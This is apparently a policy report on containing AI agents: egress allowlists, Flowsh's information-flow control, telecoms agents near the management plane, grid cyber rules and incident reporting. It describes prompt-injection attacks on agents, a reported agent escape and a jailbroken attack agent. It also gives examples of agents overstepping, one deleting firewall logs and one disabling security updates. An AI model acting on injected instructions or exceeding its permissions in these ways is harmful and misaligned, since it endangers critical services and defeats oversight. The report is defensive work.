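Mistakes in an allowlist are harder to find when the policy is complicated. OpenClaw's rules can apply to the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, and Eykholt and colleagues warn that the order of precedence is hard to understand. An audit can miss an error because the policy is valid but differs from what its author intended. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, finds that every enforcement method in a survey of the field assumes an honest policy author and that none addresses mistakes in writing the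 policy. The company can limit the damage by giving each exception an owner and an expiry date. It can also use the proxy's log to find allowlist entries that the agent never uses.

### Tracking where data came from

In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed list is either insecure or too restrictive, because the same request can be harmless before an agent reads a secret and harmful afterwards. Their system, developed mainly at Microsoft, uses information-flow control, which labels data and carries the labels along as the agent uses it. Earlier systems such as CaMeL and FIDES did this for an agent's planning and its well-defined tools. Flowsh extends it to the command line, where one command can start many programs.

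One label records whether data is trusted, and another records who may read it. When an agent combines two sources, the result is untrusted if either source was untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Cho may read one file and Ben, Cho and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cho may read a summary of the two. In the researchers' tests, Flowsh applied this rule to network requests:

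```
ALLOW a request if
    every input so far is trusted
    OR the destination may read every input so far
```

Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records every file the command opens and every site it contacts. A file's labels carry over when its contents are copied, so copying a secret into a new file does not make it public. Flowsh checks file changes before applying them and network requests before sending them, including requests that only fetch data. If a request breaks the rule, Flowsh blocks it, and the agent can ask a person for permission to try again.

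In the one-cent payment attack, the payment reference is untrusted and the ledger is confidential. The attacker's address is not an authorised reader of the ledger, so Flowsh would block the request. But an ordinary allowlist would block it too. The reconciliation agent reads untrusted and confidential data every night, and once it has done so, it may contact only the ledger's authorised readers, who are in effect an allowlist. Flowsh would be more useful for an agent that researches a subject on the open web and then compares its findings with a private report, because that agent could browse freely until it opened the report.

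Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office tasks and on 19 attacks built from those tasks. They ran each office task three times with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. They assumed that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote after it read the malicious text. One set of runs had a simulated approver who never made mistakes, and another had no approver.

| Defence | Tasks completed with approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approver | Successful attacks without approver |
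|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real restriction | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard allowlist | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Package registries only, no file changes | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

With a perfect approver, Flowsh completed more tasks than the standard allowlist and needed far fewer approvals. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task than the unrestricted setting, but completed 67.8% of runs compared with 77.5% for that setting. Real approvers make mistakes, and Kim and colleagues have not tested whether the information Flowsh provides helps people decide. Fewer requests should at least make it easier to pay attention to each one.

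Flowsh loses its advantage in completed office tasks when nobody is available to give approval, as might happen overnight. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted and confidential data. The reconciliation agent also combines the two but should do better, because it rarely needs to contact anyone who isn't allowed to read the ledger.

The standard allowlist's 7.7% comes from three runs of a single attack, which overwrote a settings file. It blocked every attempt to steal data, but those attempts all used the attacker's own server, which no sensible allowlist would include. The test therefore did not cover theft through a permitted service. Flowsh might not stop that either, because it gives each site one label and so treats an attacker's account on a permitted platform like the bank's own. Kim and colleagues suggest that future versions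 could also use the credential or the path, much as a request-level proxy does.

### How little research there is

Rashidi's July 2026 survey covers 39 papers on the security of running coding agents and classifies one of them under network egress control. That paper proposes two firewalls for messages between agents. One converts incoming messages into a fixed format, and the other limits the detail in outgoing messages. The paper does not study allowlists. The count somewhat understates the research on egress control because Rashidi puts each paper in a single category. For example, a sandbox that checks the web requests of browser agents appears under isolation.

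Other researchers see a similar gap. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) finds that almost all privacy defences for groups of agents are in applications or on the machines that run them, and argues that the network is the natural place to control egress. Pirch and colleagues observe that only some agents have even basic network filtering.

The work on SplitBench, Avalon-M1 and Flowsh all dates from November 2026, so research is increasing, but it concerns benchmarks, model training and simulated office work. The testing also has gaps. Houlamy and colleagues had agents attack SplitBench, and 307 attempts ran to completion, but they instructed the agents not to attack the proxies, whose code they reviewed separately. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements.

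None of these studies measures how well an allowlist contains working agents at a bank or hospital. Maiti comes closest, but the company had not finished moving its agents to the system with the allowlists. A regulated firm could collect some of the missing evidence by putting invented customer records in a test system and asking its security staff to try to get them out through each service on the allowlist.

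## Telecoms operators and the systems that configure their networks

An agent can cut off a telecoms operator's customers without sending any data out of the company. The healthcare company's allowlists mainly limit where data can go, but at an operator, internal connections matter at least as much. The most important are those to the management plane, the systems and connections that staff use to configure the network.

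Operators configure masts, routers and subscriber databases through the management plane. A wrong radio setting can leave one district without coverage, and a wrong routing setting can stop traffic across a country. In July 2022 a faulty routing change at the Canadian operator Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers, many of them for about a day. Engineers struggled to repair the fault because their management connections depended on the network that had failed. An AI agent with the same access as the people who made that change could make the same mistake. An egress proxy at the edge of the operator's network would not stop it, because the instruction travels between two of the operator's own machines.

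An attacker who takes over such an agent may also prefer to avoid attention. The UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) warns that attacks on the management plane tend not to be "noisy" and can continue for years.

### What Deutsche Telekom's agents do

The German operator Deutsche Telekom has used agents to change radio settings in its live network since November 2025. *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) describes the results of this system, the RAN Guardian Agent. RAN stands for radio access network, the masts and antennas that connect phones.

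Geelen explained at the launch that three agents share the work. The first searches online directories and social media for public events and estimates their size and location. The second checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, monitors them in real time and recommends changes. The third makes the changes, such as reallocating capacity or adjusting the configuration, and records the outcome. The system uses Google's Gemini models and cloud services, so part of it presumably runs outside Deutsche Telekom's own data centres.

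In their first month, the agents triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets. During Carnival in February 2026, they checked 611 mobile sites that served about 130 events and adjusted the five that reached peak load. According to Deutsche Telekom, managing a major event now takes about a minute instead of hours. At launch, the company had claimed a smaller reduction, from roughly an hour to a few minutes.

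The agent took three or four actions a day, so staff could have approved each one. Speed is a better argument for letting it act alone, because a crowd can overload a mast before anyone reads the approval request. But the operator knows about most events that draw crowds days ahead, so an engineer could approve a set of permitted changes before each large one.

The first agent reads text that anyone can write, and the third can change the network. If instructions hidden in a social media post reached the third agent, a stranger could influence how a mast operates. A false report of a festival might also lead the system to move capacity away from a real crowd. Deutsche Telekom says the system verifies event information automatically, and live measurements should show that nobody has come. An operator could reduce the risk further by letting the agents pass each other only fixed fields, such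 as place, date and expected attendance.

Deutsche Telekom is extending the approach from radio to the whole network with its next system, MINDR. It also covers the core, which identifies subscribers and directs their traffic, and the transport links between sites. Deutsche Telekom's factsheet *MINDR* (2026) describes agents that "recommend or initiate corrective actions where appropriate" under a central orchestrator. In February the company planned the first production releases for later in 2026. An executive told RCR Wireless News, in *Deutsche Telekom puts AI focus on customer services, network operations*, that MINDR was a first big step towards an autonomous network and "not just observability".

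Deutsche Telekom also works with suppliers other than Google. De Looper (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network*, reports that the company's work with OpenAI has moved from pilot to production and includes network automation. In a December interview with Pearce (2026), *DT on scaling AI assurance and building operational trust*, the company's head of AI-enabled service assurance discussed joint work with the equipment maker Ericsson.

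### Which changes need a person's approval

Ahmed Hafez, who leads Deutsche Telekom's network strategy, described the company's limits on its agents at an industry forum in 2025. According to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025), an agent can choose only from a finite list of safe actions. The agent logs each action and its result, a human team reviews them, and staff can stop the agent at any point. Hafez said the company was happy to let agents decide on most actions.

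A finite list of actions works only if software outside the agent enforces it. Even then, whether an action is safe can depend on how often the agent takes it. Switching off one frequency band at a quiet mast at night saves electricity, but switching it off at every mast in a city could overload the remaining bands.

*Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, October 2026) reported that the company would keep human approval for critical changes. Deutsche Telekom has not published which changes it considers critical, which management systems its agents can reach, how the parts in Google's cloud connect to those systems, what credentials the agents hold, or whether the three RAN Guardian agents run in separate zones.

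Deutsche Telekom's *How much should an AI agent be allowed to decide on its own?* (2026) tells business customers that they need to build in identity, access rights and human approval from the start. The company may well do so in its own network, but outsiders cannot check. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a map of the management plane would help an attacker. Publishing which kinds of change require approval would carry much less risk.

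### Trust in autonomous networks

Other operators have similar plans. TM Forum, a telecoms industry association, rates network autonomy from 0 to 5. It places the industry between 1.5 and 2.1 and is developing blueprints to help operators reach level 4, according to ovr.news' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026). In the same summary, China Mobile is furthest ahead in scale, with autonomous fault management in regions that have 660 million subscribers. A faulty action repeated across those regions could affect far more people than Deutsche Telekom's adjustments to five sites.

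Telefónica Deutschland is at an earlier stage. Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing* describes a completed trial in which agents designed complex services such as 5G network slices, which are parts of a network reserved for one customer or purpose. The operator is testing the agents in its orchestration environment, the software that turns service orders into instructions for equipment. Even a trial of service design can therefore bring agents close to the management plane if the test system has a route to live equipment.

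Daws (2026) reports in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* that TM Forum urges operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent if it cannot prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. With a log from a separate gateway, an operator can prove which instructions the agent sent and which reached the equipment, but not why the agent sent them, because a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what caused its actions.

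TM Forum is also preparing a certification for trustworthy AI governance with the consulting firm Accenture, according to Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*. An operator would still have to attack an agent's network limits to find out whether they work, because a governance certificate would not show that.

### The UK's binding rules and its code of practice

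The United Kingdom has detailed rules on access to the management plane. They are a useful guide to what an operator would have to do if it gave an agent an administrator's powers, although they do not govern Deutsche Telekom's German network.

*The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022* require operators to take appropriate and proportionate measures to design, build and maintain their networks in a way that reduces the risk of security compromises, including in older parts of the network. UK law counts anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality as a security compromise. These duties therefore cover an outage that an agent causes by mistake, even if no data leaves the network and no attacker is involved.

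The code of practice is more specific. It sets out how the government prefers operators with a relevant turnover of at least £50 million to demonstrate compliance, and the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, decides whether they comply. The government laid a revised code before Parliament on 3 June 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Telecoms* (2026) advised operators to expect it to take effect around mid-July unless either House objected. The *Explanatory memorandum to the revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2026* (2026), from DSIT, the responsible government department, confirms that the law has not changed. DSIT estimates that each operator will face a one-off cost of £1.9 million to £3.2 million for the whole revision, most of which does not concern automation.

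Under the revised code, automation is likely to be both a security critical function and a network oversight function. A security critical function can materially affect the whole network or a large part of it, and a network oversight function is a component that controls such functions. RAN Guardian's adjustments to a few masts might fall below this threshold, but a system that could change settings across radio, transport and core would almost certainly meet it. For such a system, the operator should monitor changes in real time and watch for signs of attack before anyone exploits a flaw. In its summary of the original proposals, techUK's *Telecoms security in the UK* adds that operators must keep logs of access to critical functions for at least 13 months.

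The new passages on automation refer operators to the national cyber security agency's principles for machine learning but do not mention AI agents. The passages require operators to decide which activities are suitable for automation and to name a business and operational owner for each automated process. Operators should also check that input data comes from a trusted source, which would be hard to establish for an agent that reads social media. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its international partners mentions AI agents but does not bind operators.

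One duty in the regulations covers unauthorised conduct by "persons" involved in providing the network. A language model is not a legal person, so this duty probably covers only the conduct of the people who run or instruct the agent. This limit makes little practical difference, because the general duties apply whatever the cause of a compromise.

### An agent as administrator

The UK government's code covers orchestrators and other automated management systems as well as human administrators. Operators must authorise, time-limit and monitor each administrative access and link it to a specific purpose or ticket. An agent with a permanent password for every mast would not comply. It needs fresh access for each job, and the ticket has to come from a person or another system, because an agent that can open its own tickets can justify its own access.

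Operators should also separate the management plane from their office network. The code warns against "browse-up" designs, in which an administrator uses an ordinary office computer to log in to more sensitive systems. An attacker who phishes the administrator can then follow the same route. An agent that takes requests in an office chat channel and logs in to routers has the same weakness. In the safer "browse-down" design, the administrator works from a highly trusted computer and opens less trusted material only through strong isolation.

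A privileged access workstation is a trusted, locked-down physical computer used for administration. The revised code advises against using it to directly access email, corporate applications and communication tools, and operators should allow outside connections only when essential. Suppliers that administer the network must apply the same controls, and the operator remains accountable for their work.

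The machine that runs an agent's tools can administer the network, so the principles for privileged access workstations should apply to it. It should have no web browsing or email. A call to a hosted model is an outside connection, so an operator would have to justify it as essential or run the model on its own hardware. Anyone who can edit the agent's instructions or tools can change what it does to the network, so they should make those edits from a privileged access workstation too.

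The simplest way to satisfy these principles is to keep the agent out of the management plane altogether. Whether that is possible depends on what the operator wants the agent to do.

### Reading, proposing or applying changes

| Design | What the network needs | What the agent can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Reads monitoring data | A copy of the data outside the management plane | It can leak network or customer data and mislead engineers |
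| Proposes changes for a person to apply | The same copy and a route to the ticketing system | It can also cause an outage if a person applies a harmful proposal |
| Applies changes through a restricted gateway | A gateway that holds the equipment credentials and enforces limits | It can make any harmful change the gateway permits, or far more if it breaks the gateway |

The first design is safe only if the agent reads a copy of the data rather than logging in to live equipment, even with read-only access. Equipment commonly treats whatever arrives on its management interface as trusted, so the code warns that a read-only administrator may find it relatively easy to gain the ability to change settings. The 2022 code recommended extracting the data and storing it outside the management plane, and the revision instructs operators to do so. A data diode could carry the copy out, as it does in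 some industrial plants.

The copy still needs protection, because it shows how the network fits together and where it is weak. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker's agent listed about 80 backups of monitoring data among the material it had reached. The regulations also prohibit operators from storing certain monitoring and analysis tools in listed countries or allowing access to them from there. A hosted model that analyses the data might count as such a tool, so a UK operator needs to know where its provider runs the model and where staff can access it from.

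In the second design, the agent writes a proposal, and an engineer applies it from a privileged access workstation. The agent still has no route to the equipment. The proposal should be a short form with fields for the site, setting, old value and new value, because a hijacked agent can hide a second change in a script that the engineer copies and runs. Engineers who review many proposals may also stop reading them closely, as users of Anthropic's coding agent did. Software can help by testing each proposal on a model of the network and showing the engineer how many customers the change could affect.

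The third design suits changes that have to happen within minutes. The agent sends a request to a gateway, which checks it and passes it to the equipment with a credential that the agent never sees. For an agent that manages crowds at events, an operator might set rules like these:

```
GATEWAY RULES: event agent (invented example)

ALLOW   moving capacity between frequency bands
          only at sites on tonight's approved event list
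          only within limits set by radio engineers
LIMIT   10 sites per hour
UNDO    every change when the event ends,
          or earlier if dropped calls increase
REFUSE  routing, software updates, user accounts,
          changes to these rules, everything else
```

The hourly limit gives staff time to notice a mistake before it spreads. The undo rule needs a backup on the equipment itself, since a bad change can cut the gateway's connection to a site. Some routers already provide this by restoring their previous settings after a few minutes unless an administrator confirms the new ones. Engineers also need access to the equipment that does not depend on the live network, and Rogers had no such access.

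The gateway becomes one of the most sensitive systems the operator has. OpenAI's agents escaped by attacking the one server they could reach, and a telecoms agent that took over its gateway would gain the credentials for the equipment behind it. Separate gateways for radio, transport and core, each able to reach only its own equipment, would limit that damage.

An operator can use all three designs at once. Local radio changes suit a gateway because they affect few customers and are easy to reverse. Routing and core changes can disconnect millions of people in seconds, so an agent should only propose them. Fault diagnosis needs only the copied data. Deutsche Telekom's radio agents already apply changes themselves, and their finite list of actions resembles the rules of a gateway. The company has not published whether a separate gateway enforces that list, or whether MINDR will also be able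 to apply changes itself in the core.

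## Power grids and industrial plants

A wrong command in a power station can wreck a machine or injure someone, whereas a telecoms engineer can usually reverse a bad setting. In 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory in the United States opened and closed a large diesel generator's circuit breaker while the generator was out of step with the grid, and the resulting forces broke the machine. Both commands were ordinary, and only the timing made them destructive. An allowlist that lets an agent send "close breaker" cannot prevent such damage unless something also checks the state of the equipment.

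Much industrial equipment has no way to check who sent a command. Its designers expected it to run for decades on a private network, and many of its protocols include no password or signature. Any system that can reach this equipment can usually operate it, so the owner depends heavily on keeping other systems away from it.

### The layers of a plant

Industrial firms commonly describe their networks with the Purdue model, which numbers the layers from the equipment (0) up to the business network (5). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where AI fits. CISA, the US cyber security agency, published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies, and the nine together represent seven countries.

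| Level | Example at a power company | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | A thermometer in a transformer's oil | Source of data for models |
| 1: local controllers | A controller that opens a circuit breaker | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance load |
| 2: supervision of one process | Operators' screens for one substation | Early signs of equipment trouble |
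| 3: supervision of a whole site | A historian, the database of past readings | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5: office and business networks | Email and maintenance planning | Language models and agents, often working on exported data |

Between levels 3 and 4, firms usually place a buffer network so that no office computer connects directly to a control system.

Language models are mostly used in the top two layers, partly because they are slow and unreliable. A protective relay has to trip a breaker within a fraction of a second of a short circuit, but a hosted model can take seconds to reply. According to CISA and its partners, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

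### Sending data out and keeping people in charge

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system. If the AI system logs in to collect readings, it needs a permanent way into the plant, and an attacker who takes over the AI system gets that access too. Data bound for the business network should travel one way and stop in a staging area that staff can audit. A data diode lets no traffic back into the plant. A firewall that permits only outgoing connections gives weaker protection, because replies still come back through each connection.

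Exported data also needs protection. CISA and its partners single out network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety documents, which stay useful to attackers for years. They also warn that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A diode at the plant's edge does little to isolate the plant if a supplier's monitoring device behind it has its own mobile link. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can work without the supplier's cloud and to keep the ability to switch off its AI features.

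Under the guidance, advice from an AI system should go through the plant's existing process for approving changes. Where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice, so the agencies want safety thresholds or independent sensors to signal when a person needs to step in. They also want staff to learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

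The later guidance on agents, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published on 1 May 2026, refers readers to the December document for operational technology. It adds that the people who design or run a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and it gives system resets as an example. A plant has a stronger reason than an office to follow this advice, since restarting a controller can stop the process it runs.

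Every process that uses AI should also be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA and its partners advise operators to set performance thresholds for switching back, and to write down how to bypass or replace the AI system in an emergency. They worry that staff will lose the skills this requires. In December 2015 attackers opened breakers at Ukrainian substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews were able to restore power within hours because they travelled to the substations and still knew how to switch by hand.

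The May guidance recommends that an uncertain agent stop and ask a person, but stopping isn't always safe in a plant. If an agent that controls a transformer's cooling fans halts while the fans are off, the oil may overheat. The fans should start automatically when instructions stop arriving, and engineers have to work out a safe default for every device an agent influences.

### The perimeter rule for the North American grid

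Both sets of guidance are voluntary. The high-voltage grid in North America also has binding standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. One standard, CIP-005, governs network access to the computers that run the grid.

A utility first identifies the systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, and rates their potential impact as high, medium or low. CIP-005 covers high- and medium-impact systems, while another standard, CIP-003, covers low-impact ones. FERC (2026) approved stronger protections for low-impact systems in March.

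The utility then draws an electronic security perimeter around the covered systems that use ordinary networking. Traffic can cross only at an electronic access point. MRO's *Defining Electronic Access Points and Related Inbound Outbound Access Permissions*, from one of the regional bodies that audit utilities, stresses that the access point is a single network interface and not the whole device. At each access point, the utility has to specify the permitted traffic in both directions, record a reason for each permission and deny everything else. For a substation, part of the list might look like this:

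```
ACCESS POINT: substation network (invented example)

IN    ALLOW  switching commands from the control centre
             reason: grid operation
OUT   ALLOW  transformer readings to the export server
             reason: fault prediction
BOTH  DENY   everything else
```

Default deny is therefore legally required here, while it is optional for most banks. The recorded reason also helps auditors question temporary entries that are still in place, a common weakness of allowlists.

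CIP-005 has separate rules for remote access. A person who logs in from outside must go through an intermediate server, with encryption and multi-factor authentication. The utility must also be able to see and cut off suppliers' connections, including automated ones.

These rules fit agents poorly. The current definition of interactive remote access covers access that a person starts and excludes communication between systems. The authentication rule might therefore not apply to a utility's own agent that logs in on a schedule, although the rule on suppliers' connections would still apply to a supplier's agent. A careful utility would route both agents' connections through the intermediate server.

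### Where a cloud-hosted agent falls

If a utility runs an agent in a public cloud and the agent calls a model through another company's endpoint, both the agent and the endpoint would be outside the perimeter. The perimeter surrounds devices that the utility can identify and guard, but a cloud customer usually cannot tell which machine is doing its work. NERC acknowledges that the standards' reliance on physical assets prevents compliant use of cloud services for some grid systems.

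An agent that plans next month's maintenance from exported data can stay in the cloud, outside the perimeter, because its failure would not affect the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that can open breakers meets the 15-minute test, so the utility would have to put it inside a perimeter, and it has no reliable way to do that in a public cloud. In *Waist deep in the Big Muddy*, Tom Alrich, who writes about the standards, explains that larger utilities cannot monitor or operate the grid from the cloud without risking violations of many requirements.

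A mixed design is harder to classify. The utility could run the agent's software on its own server inside the perimeter and call a hosted model from there. CIP-005 is less strict than South Korea's network separation rule and allows that connection if the utility records a reason for it. But because the model would choose the agent's actions, an auditor could reasonably argue that the model's endpoint is part of the protected system. Running the model on the utility's own hardware inside the perimeter would avoid this argument.

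In February 2026, Alrich also wrote on Energy Central, an industry website, that an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid. He opposed a suggestion that the standards treat agents like employees who have passed a background check. He saw no problem under the standards with an authorised person following a language model's advice.

Even an agent that only advises may receive protected information. If an engineer pastes details of a control system's defences into a prompt, the utility has sent them to the cloud. *Grid Transformation*, from Texas RE, another regional body, lists two more standards that apply to this information: CIP-011 on protecting it and CIP-004 on who may see it. Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address* argues that utilities can already keep this information in hosted software, but that few do because they lack guidance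 on how to comply.

### Changes to the standards

On 19 March 2026 FERC approved eleven revised standards, including a new version of CIP-005. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that the revisions allow for virtual machines and for security models that do not depend on a perimeter. The order also requires NERC to make utilities report when they skip a requirement because a device cannot meet it. FERC feared that utilities would otherwise grant themselves exceptions unnoticed. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The new versions become mandatory on 1 July 2028, the start of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months after the order took effect. Utilities that notify their regional body can adopt them from late November 2026.

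A separate NERC project covers cloud services from outside companies. Its drafting team first tried to fit them into the existing standards, but dropped that approach in August 2025 because too much would have to change. *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* (Folkerth, 2026) describes the alternative, a parallel "100-series" of standards that a utility could choose for one system at a time. Folkerth is on the team but was giving his own views.

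HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a training company's summary of the drafts, explains that security zones connected by protected paths called conduits would largely replace the perimeter. The 15-minute test would apply wherever a service runs. A cloud-hosted agent that could open breakers might then become lawful, but the utility would have to document how it divides security responsibilities with the cloud company. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that supplier contracts will be affected. NERC had approved none of the drafts by August 2026, and the team aimed to hold a first ballot later that year.

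NERC has made less progress on AI itself. *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a NERC presentation from July, lists AI and cloud use among the emerging risks that NERC is checking its standards against. *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* (Schlottmann) reports that NERC also said, in comments to the US Department of Energy, that AI can support grid operations, planning and security. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice-president, told the American Public Power Association that the operating environment "is evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development". For now, utilities have to govern agents with rules about devices and people.

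### An agent that predicts transformer faults

Large transformers sit in oil, which insulates and cools them. Overheating or electrical arcing breaks the oil down into gases such as ethylene and acetylene, so a rising gas level can signal a fault. A replacement transformer can take more than a year to arrive, which makes early warning valuable.

The December guidance works through a similar case, a fictional firm that wants 30 days' notice of generator failures. An imaginary power company could do the same for its transformers with a data diode:

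```
PLANT SIDE
  gas, temperature and load sensors
  -> historian
  -> export server
======== data diode: outward only ========
OFFICE SIDE
  -> staging server (checks format, keeps a log)
  -> copy of the readings
  -> prediction model, then the agent
  -> maintenance ticket
PEOPLE
  -> engineer orders an oil test
  -> control-room operator decides
```

A conventional statistical model calculates the probability of a transformer fault. The agent compares the result with the transformer's repair history, looks up similar cases and writes a recommendation. Because the agent runs on the office network, it can use a hosted model through an egress proxy.

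No command can travel back through the diode, so the agent cannot open a breaker, change a sensor's settings or ask for a fresh reading, even if an attacker takes it over completely. The attacker could still steal the readings on the office side, so the agent needs an allowlist as well.

The diode also blocks the receiver's confirmations, which on an ordinary connection let the sender repeat any lost messages. The export server therefore has to number its messages and send them more than once, and the staging server raises an alarm if a number is missing. The agent should also see the time of the latest reading, because otherwise a broken link could look like a healthy transformer whose gas levels never change.

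People carry the agent's advice back to the control room. The agent opens a ticket in the office system, and a maintenance engineer reads it and sends an oil sample to a laboratory. If the test confirms the fault, the engineer calls the control room. The operator checks that neighbouring transformers can carry the load and then uses the normal control system to reduce the load or disconnect the transformer. The delay hardly matters with 30 days' notice.

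The oil test is necessary because most alarms may be false. Suppose the company has 1,000 transformers, and 10 of them will develop a fault this year. If the model catches 9 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the 990 healthy ones, it raises about 29 alarms, about 20 of them false. An operator who disconnected every flagged transformer would remove about twice as many healthy ones as faulty ones. CISA and its partners therefore advise operators to compare false alarms with the underlying rate of real faults.

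An attacker could also cause false advice by hiding instructions in a contractor's repair note. These might tell the agent to report a healthy transformer as failing, perhaps while its neighbour is out of service. The diode would not stop that report, but the laboratory result would contradict it.

The agencies would prefer that operators see an AI system's performance on the screens they already use. Those screens are on the plant side of the diode, so connecting the agent to them would reopen the path the diode closed. The company could instead put a separate screen in the control room and connect it only to the office network.

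### Slower patching and weaker detection

Strict separation can weaken security. Many security products now run from the supplier's cloud, and Folkerth reports that the on-premises versions of tools for detecting attacks on individual computers are becoming less capable and more expensive. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* argues that many utilities are less secure because the standards leave them fewer services to choose from. NERC's own roadmap, which Folkerth quotes, accepts that cloud security tools can improve detection and speed up recovery. These judgements come from people who know the industry well, but none of these sources compares break-ins at utilities with and without cloud tools.

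A diode does not have to weaken detection much. The plant can send copies of its security logs out through the diode, and a cloud service can search them for signs of an attack. The service cannot disconnect an infected machine remotely, so it has to telephone someone at the plant to do it.

Patching is a bigger problem because patches have to enter the isolated network. Another grid standard, CIP-007, gives a utility 35 days to assess a new security patch and another 35 to install it or plan other protection. The South Korean trial showed that models can find flaws within hours, and attackers can use such models too. On 14 July 2026, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Anthropic's Mythos to help defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them, according to S&P Global. On the same day, US agencies warned that Russian attackers were targeting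 vulnerable network devices in sectors including energy.

Separation causes only part of the delay in patching. A plant may also have to wait for the equipment supplier to approve a patch, for engineers to test it and for a planned shutdown. An internet connection would shorten none of these waits. Separation also makes some patches less urgent by keeping attackers away from the flaw, though the Stuxnet worm showed that malicious software can still reach separated systems.

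SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms and technology group, offers a way to speed up part of this work. *SoftBank's OpenAI patching service targets 3,000 firms* (de Looper, 2026) reported on 16 July that the company is rolling out a security service based on OpenAI's technology to Japan's 3,000 critical infrastructure operators. The service plans patches but people deploy them, similar to the design in which a telecoms agent proposes changes for an engineer to apply.

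The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples that support this division of labour. In the first, an agent that installs patches has broad permission to change files, so when an insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", it deletes the logs. In the second, an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. The second is a particular danger in power stations and factories, where staff may well give an agent that goal. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised organisations that use agents for cyber defence to log what the agents do and keep a way to halt them.

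A patch-planning service needs an inventory of each plant's equipment and software, which is the kind of information operators should protect under the December guidance. A provider that held these inventories for thousands of operators would be an attractive target for attackers, and one bad plan could reach many plants at once. An operator could limit both risks by sending only the product names and version numbers the plan requires and testing each patch on a spare controller before installing it on a live one.

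## When a contained incident must be reported

When the egress proxy blocks the reconciliation agent's request to the attacker's address, the bank has a contained incident. The main notification laws for banks, power companies and telecoms operators have no separate category for contained incidents. Their reporting thresholds depend on harm to a system, disruption of a service, unauthorised access or exposed data. An agent can therefore cause a reportable incident while staying within all its network limits, for example if staff shut it down and payments stop. Conversely, a sandbox escape may not have to be reported if the agent reaches no important system or data.

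### Definitions, thresholds and deadlines

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 36-hour rule | Banks | Actual harm to a system or its data, with actual or likely material disruption | 36 hours after the bank determines that this has happened |
| DORA | EU financial firms | An effect on critical services, plus either malicious access or two other thresholds | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness |
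| NIS2 | EU energy, telecoms, health and other firms | Actual or possible severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| GDPR | Any organisation that decides how to use personal data | A security breach that affects personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after awareness |
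| CIP-008 | North American utilities with high- or medium-impact systems | A malicious act or suspicious event that compromises a protected system, or tries to | 1 hour, or the end of the next day for an attempt |
| UK Communications Act 2003 | Telecoms operators | A significant effect on the network, or access that could lead to one | As soon as reasonably practicable |

A US bank has to apply two definitions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), an event is a computer-security incident only if it has done "actual harm" to a system or its information, meaning that an outsider has seen the data, the data is no longer correct, or people cannot use the system. The incident becomes a notification incident if it has materially disrupted or degraded the bank's business, or is reasonably likely to. The second definition covers service to a material portion of customers, business lines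 whose failure would cause a material loss, and operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability.

The rule also applies to small community banks (OCC, 2021). Cooley, a law firm, notes that the 36 hours begin only when the incident meets both definitions, so a bank can often argue that time spent investigating does not count. Suppliers have a separate duty to tell affected banks as soon as possible about an incident that may disrupt their services for four hours or more, according to the Texas Bankers Association. This duty could apply to a company that runs the reconciliation agent for a bank.

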